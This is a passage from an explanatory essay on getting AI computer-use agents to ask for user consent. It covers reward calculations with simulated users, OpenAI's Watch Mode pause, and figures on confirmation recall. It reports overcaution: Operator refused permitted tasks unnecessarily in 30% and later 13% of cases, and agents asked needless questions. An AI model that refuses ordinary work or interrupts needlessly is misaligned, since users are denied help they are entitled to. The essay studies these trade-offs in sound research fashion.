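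Another option is to simulate a user who sometimes says no when the agent asks for consent. The Qwen team's simulated user supplies missing facts, and Anthropic mentions simulated users in its training transcripts, but neither reports how this training affected requests for consent.

Suppose the user would refuse a share d of the proposed actions, and the checker fails any run in which the agent takes an action that the user would have refused. If the agent asks and stops after a refusal, the run passes. When the user approves, the agent succeeds with probability s. Asking takes one extra step, which multiplies the reward by the discount factor γ. The expected rewards are

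(1 − d)s without asking

γ[(1 − d)s + d] with asking

With s = 80%, γ = 0.99 and a user who refuses 10% of the time, the agent's average reward is 0.72 without asking and 0.81 with asking. If the user always approves, the average is 0.80 without asking and 0.79 with asking, so training slowly discourages asking. Asking gives a higher reward once the user refuses more than about 0.8% of actions. A simulated user therefore needs to refuse only occasionally to keep the agent asking, but the checker has to penalize the agent for taking actions the user would refuse.

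Developers can also enforce a pause through software. OpenAI's Watch Mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Training can't weaken this safeguard, because it doesn't depend on the agent's decision to ask. But it works only on sites that the developers have identified as sensitive, and it requires the user to keep watching.

### The cost of needless questions

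An agent could reach 100% confirmation recall by asking before every click, but few people would want to use it. Recall counts only the actions that need consent, so it doesn't measure how many unnecessary questions the agent asks. OpenAI's system cards report recall but not the rate of unnecessary confirmations.

They do report unnecessary refusals, a related drawback of caution. OpenAI deliberately made the first Operator very cautious about accepting requests. On a standard chat test, it avoided unnecessary refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. On a different test, which used agent tasks, the first Operator refused unnecessarily 30% of the time and the later o3 version 13%. The o3 version also had slightly higher confirmation recall. Evidently, an agent can refuse fewer tasks without becoming less likely to ask for confirmation.

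Wu and colleagues' normal screens test more directly for needless questions, because asking there counts as an error. Success on these screens rose after training, from 37.8% to 48.2% for the smaller model and from 61.0% to 70.1% for the larger one. Training the models to ask therefore did not make them worse at ordinary steps. Wu and colleagues also prevent the agent from asking a second question after the user answers, which limits interruptions but forces the agent to act even if the answer is unclear.

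Even a low rate of needless questions can be tiresome over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 screens and only one requires consent. If the agent also asks on 5% of the other 19, it asks about one needless question per task, which is roughly half of all its questions. In VeriOS, about 60% of the screenshots called for a question. An agent trained on such a mixture might ask too often in ordinary use, where most screens are routine.

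Needless questions can also make the necessary ones less effective, because users may start approving requests without reading them. If an agent asks before 92% of its mistaken actions but users catch only half of the mistakes they are asked about, confirmation prevents 46% of all mistakes. If the agent asks before only 80% of its mistaken actions but users catch 90% of those, confirmation prevents 72%.
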